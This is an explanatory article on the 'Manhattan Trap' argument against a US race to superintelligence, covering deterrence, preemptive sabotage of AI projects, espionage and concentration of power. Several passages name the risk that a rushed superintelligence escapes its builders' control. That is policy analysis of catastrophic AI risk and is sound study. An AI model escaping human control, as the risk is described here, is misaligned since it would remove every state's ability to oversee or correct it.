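# The argument that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating

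## The case for racing and the 2024 argument against it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would far exceed human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024, several prominent advocates in the United States argued that the country should build ASI before China does, because the first state to have it could defeat any other. That December, Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They started from the advocates' premises and concluded that a state that tries to win the race puts itself in more danger than one that agrees with its rivals to hold back.

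### Why superintelligence might decide the balance of power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap between ASI and people might be as wide as the gap between people and frogs. The step from AGI to ASI could be short. An AI that does research as well as a human engineer can work on its successor, the successor can do the same work better, and each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the use of coding agents in AI engineering. They also report doubts, including that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement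 and production before it has any effect.

If an intelligence explosion does happen, the first state to have one gains an enormous and extremely fast research workforce, which it can use to design weapons. Most of the case for racing follows from this.

### The advocates' case in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing at greatest length. On 4 June 2024 he released a book-length manuscript, "Situational Awareness", which predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) thought the assumptions behind this prediction needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner set out the argument about rivalry between states in the section *The Free World Must Prevail*.

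Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. In 1991, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to do decades of military research so quickly that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would create a similar gap. In a very rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and a nuclear power can retaliate against an attacker with better technology. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome this deterrent too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch, and robot factories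 could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. All of this is conjecture about machines that do not exist, and specialists disagree about it. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even ASI would struggle to overcome them.

Aschenbrenner then argues that China could compete. In 2024 American laboratories were ahead, but Chinese firms could make chips that he judged good enough. China had also built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought electricity would limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would. He argues that China could steal the algorithms it lacked. It might even steal the weights of a finished model (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work) and then start its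 own intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner sees political as well as military stakes. A dictator with superintelligence could command robot soldiers and police who never disobey, and so rule without fear of a coup or a revolt. Such a dictatorship might never end, unlike those of the past. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because a party that broke it with a secret crash program could gain a decisive edge within months. He hopes instead that the democracies will have a lead of about two years and can use part of it to make the technology safe.

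He expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least at the start, and writes in a footnote that states would be tempted to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy gained a permanent lead. Katzke and Futerman's first objection therefore starts from a premise that the fullest advocate of racing had already accepted.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a less clear example of a race advocate. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about the good that AI could do in medicine, poverty and government. It describes "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026. Katzke and Futerman quote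 his call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and his hope for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the predominance the United States had after the Soviet Union fell. But Amodei also rejects the picture of a world transformed within days. Experiments and factories take time no matter how intelligent the people or machines running them are, and he expects this to limit powerful AI, at least at first. Such limits make it less likely that AI would produce the sudden leap in military power that Aschenbrenner describes.

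The third statement came from an official body. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved and which is dated 19 November, holds 32 recommendations. The first of the ten that the commission marked as most important is for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission proposed two means:

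- contracts over several years, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies;
- a "DX Rating" from the secretary of defense for items in the AI supply chain, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders ahead of others.

The commission's reasoning is more general than Aschenbrenner's. The chapter behind its recommendation, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that whichever country gains a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor, especially where moving first brings an advantage. The chapter also found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, while China was having mixed success, so the commission was asking the country already ahead to start racing. The commission's definition of AGI covers two different things. It begins with systems "as good as or better than" people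 in every cognitive domain, which is how most researchers use the term, but then says these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to ASI.

### Deterrence and preemption

The reply to the case for racing depends on how nuclear deterrence works. Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking each other because each could strike back with weapons that survived a first blow, such as those on submarines. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States might win an all-out war with China, but it is not willing to lose a major city to do so. Deterrence holds only as long as the retaliatory forces can survive an attack. Washington and Moscow recognized this in a 1990 joint statement that gave priority to "highly survivable" systems so that neither side would have an incentive to strike first. A state that could find and destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once could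 attack without fear of retaliation.

Deterrence also protects an ASI project while it is under way, since a rival that bombs American data centers risks an American response. A large part of the dispute is over whether a rival would take that risk.

In the ASI debate, such an attack is called preemption. Strategists usually distinguish a preemptive attack, which forestalls an enemy attack that seems imminent, from a preventive one, which removes a capability that might become a threat later. Governments and lawyers find it much easier to excuse the first. In these terms, bombing a data center to stop an ASI that is still months or years from completion would nearly always be preventive. Katzke and Futerman do not draw the distinction. They call such attacks preemptive simply because they must come before the ASI exists; on the racing argument's own assumption, any later attack would be too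 late. Their term covers cyberattacks, conventional strikes and limited nuclear strikes, and is easiest to read throughout as any attack or sabotage by a rival to stop an ASI project before its builders finish.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, of the research organization Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, describe their paper as an internal critique, an argument that accepts an opponent's premises and shows that they lead to a conclusion the opponent does not want. Katzke and Futerman assume that ASI would be a decisive weapon, and that states put their survival first and understand what ASI could do, because the case for racing depends on both assumptions.

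Katzke and Futerman argue that if ASI would let its first owner defeat even a nuclear power, a rival who knows this has good reason to attack, sabotage or steal from the project before it succeeds. If the project survives, its builders, rushing to finish a system stronger than any army, may lose control of it. If they keep control, the few people who command the system will have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, and could end democracy whenever they chose. To win the race, a state would have to avoid war, then loss of control, then the concentration of power. Both sides would be better off if nobody ran these risks, so each has reason to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the two sides could monitor each other well enough to maintain that trust, because a project of the necessary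 size would be hard to hide.

Only the first barrier depends on what a rival does. A state that raced alone and met no resistance would still face the other two, so a reader who thinks that China would never dare to attack has answered only the first.

Parts of the argument had appeared before December. In July, Futerman, writing as Deogin (2024), attacked Aschenbrenner's case in *Against Aschenbrenner*. He drew on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears, which argued that great powers so often fail to deal with threats to all of humanity because a story about protecting the nation tends to win out over a story about protecting everyone. Futerman accused Aschenbrenner of telling the first kind of story, and of making the dangerous world he described more likely by describing it as he did. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark criticized the plan for democracies to get ahead together, which Amodei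 and the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, called the "entente" strategy. He argued that it was flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

The December paper is closer to Tegmark's approach than to Futerman's own earlier one. In July Futerman wanted governments to treat AI as a danger to humanity first and to the nation second. In December he and Katzke say that cooperation does not depend on states taking humanity's point of view, since a government that cares only about its own survival should still prefer not to race. That makes the argument harder for a national security official to wave away. It also ties the argument to the premises, and it has much less to offer anyone who doubts that ASI would be decisive. (Such a person, to be fair, has little reason to race either.)

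### Which race the argument opposes

Katzke and Futerman object to a race to ASI, but not to the United States keeping a general lead in AI, which they describe as a separate policy and the dominant aim in American politics at the time. They distinguish the two because, they argue, AI short of superintelligence would probably spread through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. A country could then gain a great deal by using AI well, even if it hadn't invented it first, and its rivals could maintain rough military parity by doing the same. That process has no finish line, so a rival has no deadline by which it must attack.

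In practice the two policies are hard to tell apart from outside, because both use the same chips, data centers and engineers. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 9 April 2025), which rewrote the argument for a policy audience, says that the United States "seems to be moving" toward a Manhattan-style program. It cites new export controls on chips and models, an order by President Biden to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, and the Stargate Project, a private data center venture whose investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. (The paper puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's money.) All of these steps fit the aim of a general lead at least as well. If a sympathetic observer who knows Washington's language and press can read them as steps toward ASI, a suspicious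 one in Beijing could do so more easily.

Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could refer to either contest. In October 2026, they judged that a narrative of a race had taken hold in the United States but that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The 2025 article goes further than the paper in two ways. First, it proposes a dialogue between Washington and Beijing on ASI, shared methods of verification, and perhaps an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Second, it says that war, loss of control and the concentration of power make winning "nearly impossible". The paper had called these barriers that a state would need to overcome, and took no position on how likely loss of control is. The article uses stronger wording without giving a new estimate of any of the three risks.

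## The premises: a decisive weapon and states that know it

Katzke and Futerman adopt two premises from advocates of racing without arguing for them. The first is that ASI would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states are rational, put survival first and understand what ASI would mean.

### What an internal critique can prove

Katzke and Futerman argue from premises that advocates of racing hold, which lets them leave aside the questions on which researchers disagree most, such as when ASI might arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it. But an internal critique of this kind applies only to people who hold its premises, so an advocate can give up a premise and still recommend racing if some other reason for it remains.

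Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a similar method and divide the case for racing into four assumptions:

- it is technically feasible to build AGI soon;
- a state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive advantage;
- national security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage;
- some other actor is racing or is likely to.

They grant all four while setting out the risks, then later dispute the second and fourth. The fourth matters here because it does not follow from Katzke and Futerman's premises. Two states can both know what ASI would do and both want to survive while neither is building it. Anyone who says that the United States must race because China is racing therefore needs evidence that China is racing.

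### The two conditions for a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman say that ASI would be decisive only under two conditions. First, it must produce an extremely rapid leap in military capability. Military advantage is relative, so if ASI improved armed forces a little at a time, other states could start projects of their own and stay roughly level. A state that was a year behind would be a year behind in small improvements, which it could survive. One state could in principle build up a decisive advantage slowly if nobody competed or interfered, but Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely. They say the case for racing needs ASI to resemble the atomic bomb, a single development that changes the balance of power at once. (Whether so sudden a jump would give a rival enough warning to interfere is a separate difficulty.)

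Second, ASI must defeat nuclear deterrents, because a nuclear power that can still retaliate is too dangerous to conquer.

These conditions explain why the argument is about ASI and not AGI, which a state could exploit without having invented it. Katzke and Futerman add that a collection of narrow systems, each superhuman at one task, might bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI. They cite a 2023 article on gradual spread, "Engines of power" by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, which compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies that many industries can use, such as electricity. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured,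 and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument, because his way past nuclear deterrence includes drone swarms and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He could reply that electricity never did research or ran a factory by itself, so its history is a poor guide to a technology that might do both. That is a fair reply, but it means the first condition depends on an intelligence explosion that quickly extends to manufacturing as well as research.

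### Whether ASI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

James Fearon disputes the second condition in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so his argument also applies to ASI.

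Fearon starts from a point that the strategist Thomas Schelling made in the 1960s, that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a state like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, despite vast American superiority in warheads, tanks and money. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome.

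To undo this, ASI would have to enable either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defense against whatever weapons remain.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons at about the same time. If, to invent some numbers, the enemy has 200 such targets and each attack independently has a 99.9 percent chance of success, there is still about an 18 percent chance that at least one target survives. Fearon also thinks nobody could estimate the chance of success, because the operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps that no one can rehearse in the real world. The defender can add decoys to make the problem harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist's 2023 book on AI and nuclear deterrence, which argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, however good the computer.

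The defender could also hide nuclear weapons in the attacker's country, on the seabed or in remote orbits. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to a colleague. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, and a state can lower the risk by isolating those systems more rigorously from outside networks.

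Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and enough of them, with decoys, would overwhelm any tracking system. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons brought in by other means. Smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason why they could not move small nuclear devices the same way.

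He concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that the arms race to restore deterrence would be costly and could be dangerous. He cannot rule out a reckless leader. AI that could control minds would defeat his argument, though he regards this as fanciful. His case also assumes that the defender adapts, at a speed that he says depends on political and organizational circumstances. If the jump took months, a bureaucracy that needs years could adapt too late, so the first condition affects the second. But some of his countermeasures, such as isolating command systems, do not require advanced AI, and a worried government could begin them now.

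Fearon also objects to the way people argue about ASI. He compares it to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If advocates can credit ASI with any power that physics allows, they can answer every countermeasure by inventing a new power to beat it. He adds that racing would make little sense on that assumption, because no institution, including one's own government, could be trusted with those powers. The only rational course would be to try to destroy all such work everywhere. Fearon thus reaches a harsher version of Katzke and Futerman's conclusion from a premise that he rejects.

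Rendall and colleagues think he dismisses superintelligence too easily. A threat can be probable even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people speculating about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive. It also makes it harder to be certain that ASI would be decisive, and advocates of racing need near certainty to justify a crash program.

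The volume's editors, drawing on a chapter by Karl Mueller, point out that fear of a disarming strike could move a state to act even if such a strike were technically impossible. So if Fearon's argument is right and ASI cannot defeat a deterrent, the prize of the race disappears, but the danger of war remains for as long as a government with missiles thinks ASI can.

### Whether any single step would be decisive

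Fearon asks what the most advanced AI could do to a nuclear power, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how far ahead the winner would have to be. They number AI systems by capability, with today's at level 1, the next at level 2, and so on. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that at some level the leader gains a decisive advantage over everyone below it, even a rival one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this far from obvious. A country with a level 30 system might dominate one whose best system is at level 15, but not one at level 29. If so, a decisive advantage requires a very long lead, and being first by a few months is worth little.

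A long lead may be hard to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner on diminishing returns to computing power and data, which make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's weights. On a common five-level security scale, people who study the subject generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only a developer at level 5 could stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal American weights. He uses this to argue for better security, but until that security exists, the risk of theft is also a reason to doubt that the United States would keep a lead for long.

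An intelligence explosion could overturn all of this, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their arguments are not conclusive. An AI that finds more efficient training methods could help produce a better model, which could find still better methods, and the leader might then pull away quickly. It is unknown whether each improvement would make the next one harder. They add that very fast progress makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* similarly argues that breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough that its owner can defend, and that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt the runaway self-improvement that would supply one.

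The United States does have a large lead in hardware. In May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. An advocate of racing can fairly call that the beginning of a long lead. But hardware is only one input, and nobody knows how many of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's levels a five-to-one advantage in it would translate into.

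The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a policy institute in Washington, takes up the step from capability to power in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian newspaper's account of the report, Stokes identifies five channels through which AGI could change the balance between states:

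- faster growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- the risk of losing control of the systems;
- wider political consequences.

Stokes argues that having AGI first would not by itself bring supremacy, because a country would still have to turn it into growth, influence and military strength. A country that lost control of its AGI could lose power instead of gaining it. Stokes is writing about AGI, which he distinguishes from superintelligence (ASI), so he does not refute the claim that ASI would be decisive. But he weakens the USCC's recommendation that Congress pursue a race to AGI. The USCC has to show either that AGI would be decisive or that ASI would soon follow.

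### Whether states know it, and whether they are racing

The second premise describes how states behave. Katzke and Futerman adopt defensive realism, the theory that states act mainly to survive and be secure, and treat expansion as secondary at most. They also assume that states are rational and well informed about ASI. Advocates of racing need this assumption too, since a government that has never taken ASI seriously has no motive to race for it.

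Official Chinese language gives only a little support to the idea that Beijing is in such a race. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that the fifteenth Five-Year Plan includes exploring paths toward developing AGI. Stokes concludes that AGI is not currently a formally defined national goal in China, though it is becoming more important in the country's technology policy and some Chinese companies and institutions name it as a long-term aim. He also notes heavy investment in robotics and "embodied AI" (AI that acts in the physical world). Some researchers think this work could offer an alternative route to general intelligence, through systems that learn a model of how the world behaves. A policy of exploring paths toward AGI is consistent with a later race, but it is much less than a national crash program.

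Several American analysts describe the same divergence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers are racing along other axes of progress because of industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) says that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. In September 2026, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, CNAS's *Sharper* described the two countries' strategies as "dramatically different", but it also described both governments as bidding for global leadership.

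Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in "The most dangerous fiction", finds that neither China's public rhetoric nor the public evidence on its investment and concentration of resources supports the view that it is racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these actors probably believe the story and that others may be inflating the threat deliberately. They say much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat.

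Their own judgment that China does not yet appear to be racing is more careful, since it covers only what China says and does "at any rate in public". They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The limit to public behavior matters because chips, data centers, electricity and engineers all have ordinary civilian uses, and Stokes considers AI in many respects harder for intelligence agencies to monitor than a nuclear program. Public evidence can show that Beijing has neither announced a race nor visibly organized its economy around one, but it reveals much less about a secret project, particularly a small one at an early stage.

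Washington talks about racing far more than Beijing does. The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and wrote in it that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026 Donald Trump insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, compares the plan's approach to the race for the atomic bomb.

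American policy does not fully match this language. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The sales make more sense if the government wants commercial leadership than if it expects the first owner of ASI to rule the world, since the chips would help China build ASI. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave other signs that no race to AGI had begun: governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and developers published the weights of many frontier models. All of these could change quickly.

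It is also unclear whether either government believes in ASI. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. If China's leaders dismiss it, they have little reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has little reason to hurry to beat them. Advocates of racing therefore cannot use Chinese disbelief to play down the risk of attack without also weakening their case for racing.

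That ignorance might not last. An American government that spent hundreds of billions of dollars on ASI, and explained why, would encourage China's leaders to believe in it too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way, and Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. So the second premise could become true during a race even if it was false at the start.

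### If a state wants dominance

Katzke and Futerman say that the advocates want the United States to race to prevent a threat, not to expand or gain hegemony. This is a generous reading of some of them. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", and the Trump administration, as Rendall and colleagues note, has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance". *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a belief in Washington, which does not depend on ASI, that the United States could "lock in" its advantages in chips, cloud computing and frontier research and so secure lasting dominance.

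If ASI really is decisive, a state that wants only safety can accept either having ASI itself or being able to check that nobody has it. A state that wants dominance can get it only by having ASI. An agreement not to build ASI would protect such a state from defeat but would also rule out dominance, so it needs a stronger reason to sign. It might still sign if it thought it would probably lose the race, or that the race would probably end in war or in an AI that nobody controls. A government willing to accept a high risk of its own destruction for a chance at dominance could reject the argument without making a logical error.

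The race is at least as dangerous when a state wants to dominate its rivals as when it only wants to defend itself. An AI out of control threatens a conqueror as much as a defender, and rivals have more to fear from a government that says it wants to dominate them. They may not be able to tell an aggressive project from a defensive one, because both would use the same machines. But the argument for cooperation loses some of its force when a state wants dominance, whether that state is the United States or China. An advocate of racing who believes that Beijing wants hegemony can reasonably expect it to sign an agreement and cheat, and then much depends on whether the United States could detect the cheating.

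Some advocates would answer that American dominance is better for the world than Chinese dominance, since a democracy might leave other countries alone or spread democracy to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as a moral case for racing, separate from the case based on national interest, and think their objections count against both. The moral case gives an advocate a reason to prefer winning to mutual restraint even where national safety does not require it. But it also depends on the American project staying under democratic control, which Katzke and Futerman doubt.

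### What is left if a premise is false

The table takes the premises one at a time and supposes that only the one named is false.

| If this is false | Case for racing | Case against racing |
|---|---|---|
| ASI brings a sudden leap in military power | A general lead is still useful, but being first matters much less | A rival has less reason to attack by a deadline; control is probably easier |
| ASI can defeat nuclear deterrents | Economic and conventional gains remain; the winner cannot safely conquer a nuclear power | War remains possible if a rival wrongly believes in the threat; concentration of power at home remains possible |
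| Rivals understand what ASI would mean | A state could build ASI with less resistance, but has no rival to beat | The danger of attack falls until rivals catch on; the dangers of losing control and of concentrated power remain |
| States put survival first | Stronger for a state that will gamble for dominance | The dangers remain and rivals have more to fear; agreement is harder |

In the first two rows, the cases for and against racing both get weaker, but the case for racing loses more. If states wrongly believe that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon, they could still go to war over it, but the winner of the race would not get the weapon it expected.

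An advocate of racing can use those two rows to avoid the strict form of the argument. The USCC, for example, speaks of tipping the balance of power, which does not require a weapon that nobody can resist. Someone who expects ASI to bring a large but not decisive advantage can say that a rival would have no compelling reason to risk war over it. Katzke and Futerman's premises then do not apply. The advantage could still be worth having. Fearon points out that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

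But this advocate has to give up most of what made racing seem urgent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finish line, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race. Without a decisive advantage, the winner could not dominate all the countries that lost, and they might eventually catch up. That makes it much harder to argue that the United States should accept a serious risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second. Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty also weakens, because a party that cheated for a few months would gain something, but not permanent control over the others. The advocate would be defending a general lead in AI, which Katzke and Futerman do not oppose.

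Even the money might be better spent elsewhere. Fearon suggests that the greatest military effects may go to whichever country works out how to use AI to make its defense industry radically more efficient. He thinks this depends more on the country's government and society than on the AI itself. Stokes likewise attributes the gains to what a country does with the technology. An advocate of this milder kind would still have to explain why the government should prioritize spending on reaching ASI first over spending on better factories and faster adoption.

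## Why a rival would attack or sabotage the project first

If ASI would be a decisive weapon and every great power knows it, an American project to build it looks very threatening to China and Russia. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival might rationally attack such a project before it succeeded, even at some risk of nuclear war. The same reasoning would apply to the United States if China were building ASI, but they and most people who have responded to them write about the United States as the country that races.

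### A limited strike now or subjection later

An ASI that could destroy China's nuclear weapons would leave the country at an adversary's mercy, and no outcome is worse for a state that puts survival first. Katzke and Futerman add that Chinese strategists already have a related concept, "asymmetric strategic stability," which depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. ASI would permanently end one side's vulnerability.

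Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try to wipe out the American lead by destroying enough data centers and chip factories through a cyberattack, a conventional strike or, at the extreme, tactical nuclear weapons. An all-out attack on the United States would not help China, because, as they concede, full-scale nuclear retaliation would threaten China about as badly as an American ASI would. But Washington would also want to avoid nuclear war, so it might limit its response to a smaller attack. A rival could then prefer a risk of nuclear war to the near certainty of permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman cite Russian military planners who have recently suggested limited nuclear strikes. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though its nuclear buildup has cast some doubt on this. Even if kept, that promise would not rule out a cyberattack or conventional missiles.

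A rival would have to strike before the ASI was finished, because if it waited it would have no way left to resist. Advocates of racing cannot consistently reply that China would wait and deter a finished ASI, because if China could do that, the ASI would not be decisive and the United States would have much less reason to hurry.

Having non-nuclear weapons may make a rival more willing to attack. A government that could stop the project only with nuclear weapons would probably expect a nuclear reply and hold back. One that could ruin a training run with malware may think it can succeed without provoking a full-scale response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe rivals starting with espionage and covert sabotage, and attacking data centers only if those fail. Kreps and colleagues draw a related point from Karl Mueller's chapter in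 their edited volume, that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

A rival could also misjudge how the United States would respond. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that AI infrastructure supports so much of American economic and military power that Washington might see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended. Delaney adds that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior. So if China did act, it would be much more likely to start with cyberattacks than missile strikes.

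Washington could promise not to use ASI against China, but China would have good reason to doubt the promise. Bargaining theorists have long argued that an expected shift in power can cause a war even when both sides have complete information, because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this to AI. A country that breaks its word normally loses reputation and future cooperation, but a country with ASI might not care about either. Even a president who made the promise sincerely might leave office, or might find dominance more tempting once it was within reach.

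### The three ways out

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state could race without a significant risk of war if its nuclear-armed rivals did not understand ASI, if it could mislead them about its progress, or if the rivals expected to win. Katzke and Futerman reject all three possibilities.

They say that if China does not understand ASI, the United States has nobody to race against. An advocate of racing could answer that China may come to understand ASI later, so the best time to race is before it does. This works only if the United States can finish without alerting China. There is some evidence that China's armed forces already watch American AI closely. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study which found that Chinese military researchers reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing system, consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. This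 suggests that a private laboratory's project could alarm Beijing as much as a government's. However, Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed ASI.

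Katzke and Futerman think secrecy would fail because a project of this size leaves too many traces. A foreign intelligence service could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers. Training the most advanced models currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), probably makes projects both visible and open to sabotage. But developers might learn to spread training over many sites or to get by with much less computing power, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote. A government might also hide a data center inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of electricity.

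A project's progress is easier to hide than its existence. Satellites can show a new data center and its power lines, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training the next model. Mueller expects outsiders to find it difficult to monitor progress toward AGI with any precision. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on China realizing that the United States is close to ASI, and China would probably need spies or access to the laboratories' networks, as well as satellites, to learn that.

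The remaining possibility is that a rival does not attack because it expects to win. Katzke and Futerman object that this would require a dangerously close race in which almost all AI resources went into ASI, leaving no spare time for the safety work that advocates of racing hope a lead will allow. Recent estimates suggest that China has little reason to expect to win. According to a late 2026 article from 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI.

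But a rival might hold back without expecting to win. Mueller suggests that China could choose to be a "fast follower", leaving the pioneering work to American firms and then exploiting it. Delaney also thinks that if progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing models, the American lead may never become large enough to threaten China. In either case, China would only need to believe that it could stay close enough to be safe. That belief would be mistaken on Katzke and Futerman's premises, because a state slightly behind in the race for a decisive weapon would still be helpless against it. But China's leaders could hold that belief anyway, since they might believe in superintelligence without believing that a few months' delay would be fatal.

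### The espionage dilemma

A rival that can steal a project's work has less need to attack the project. Katzke and Futerman argue that this creates a dilemma for the country that races. If its adversaries can steal its research or model weights, they may keep pace easily, and the race may produce no lasting lead. If they cannot, they fall behind with no easy way to catch up, and may decide to attack.

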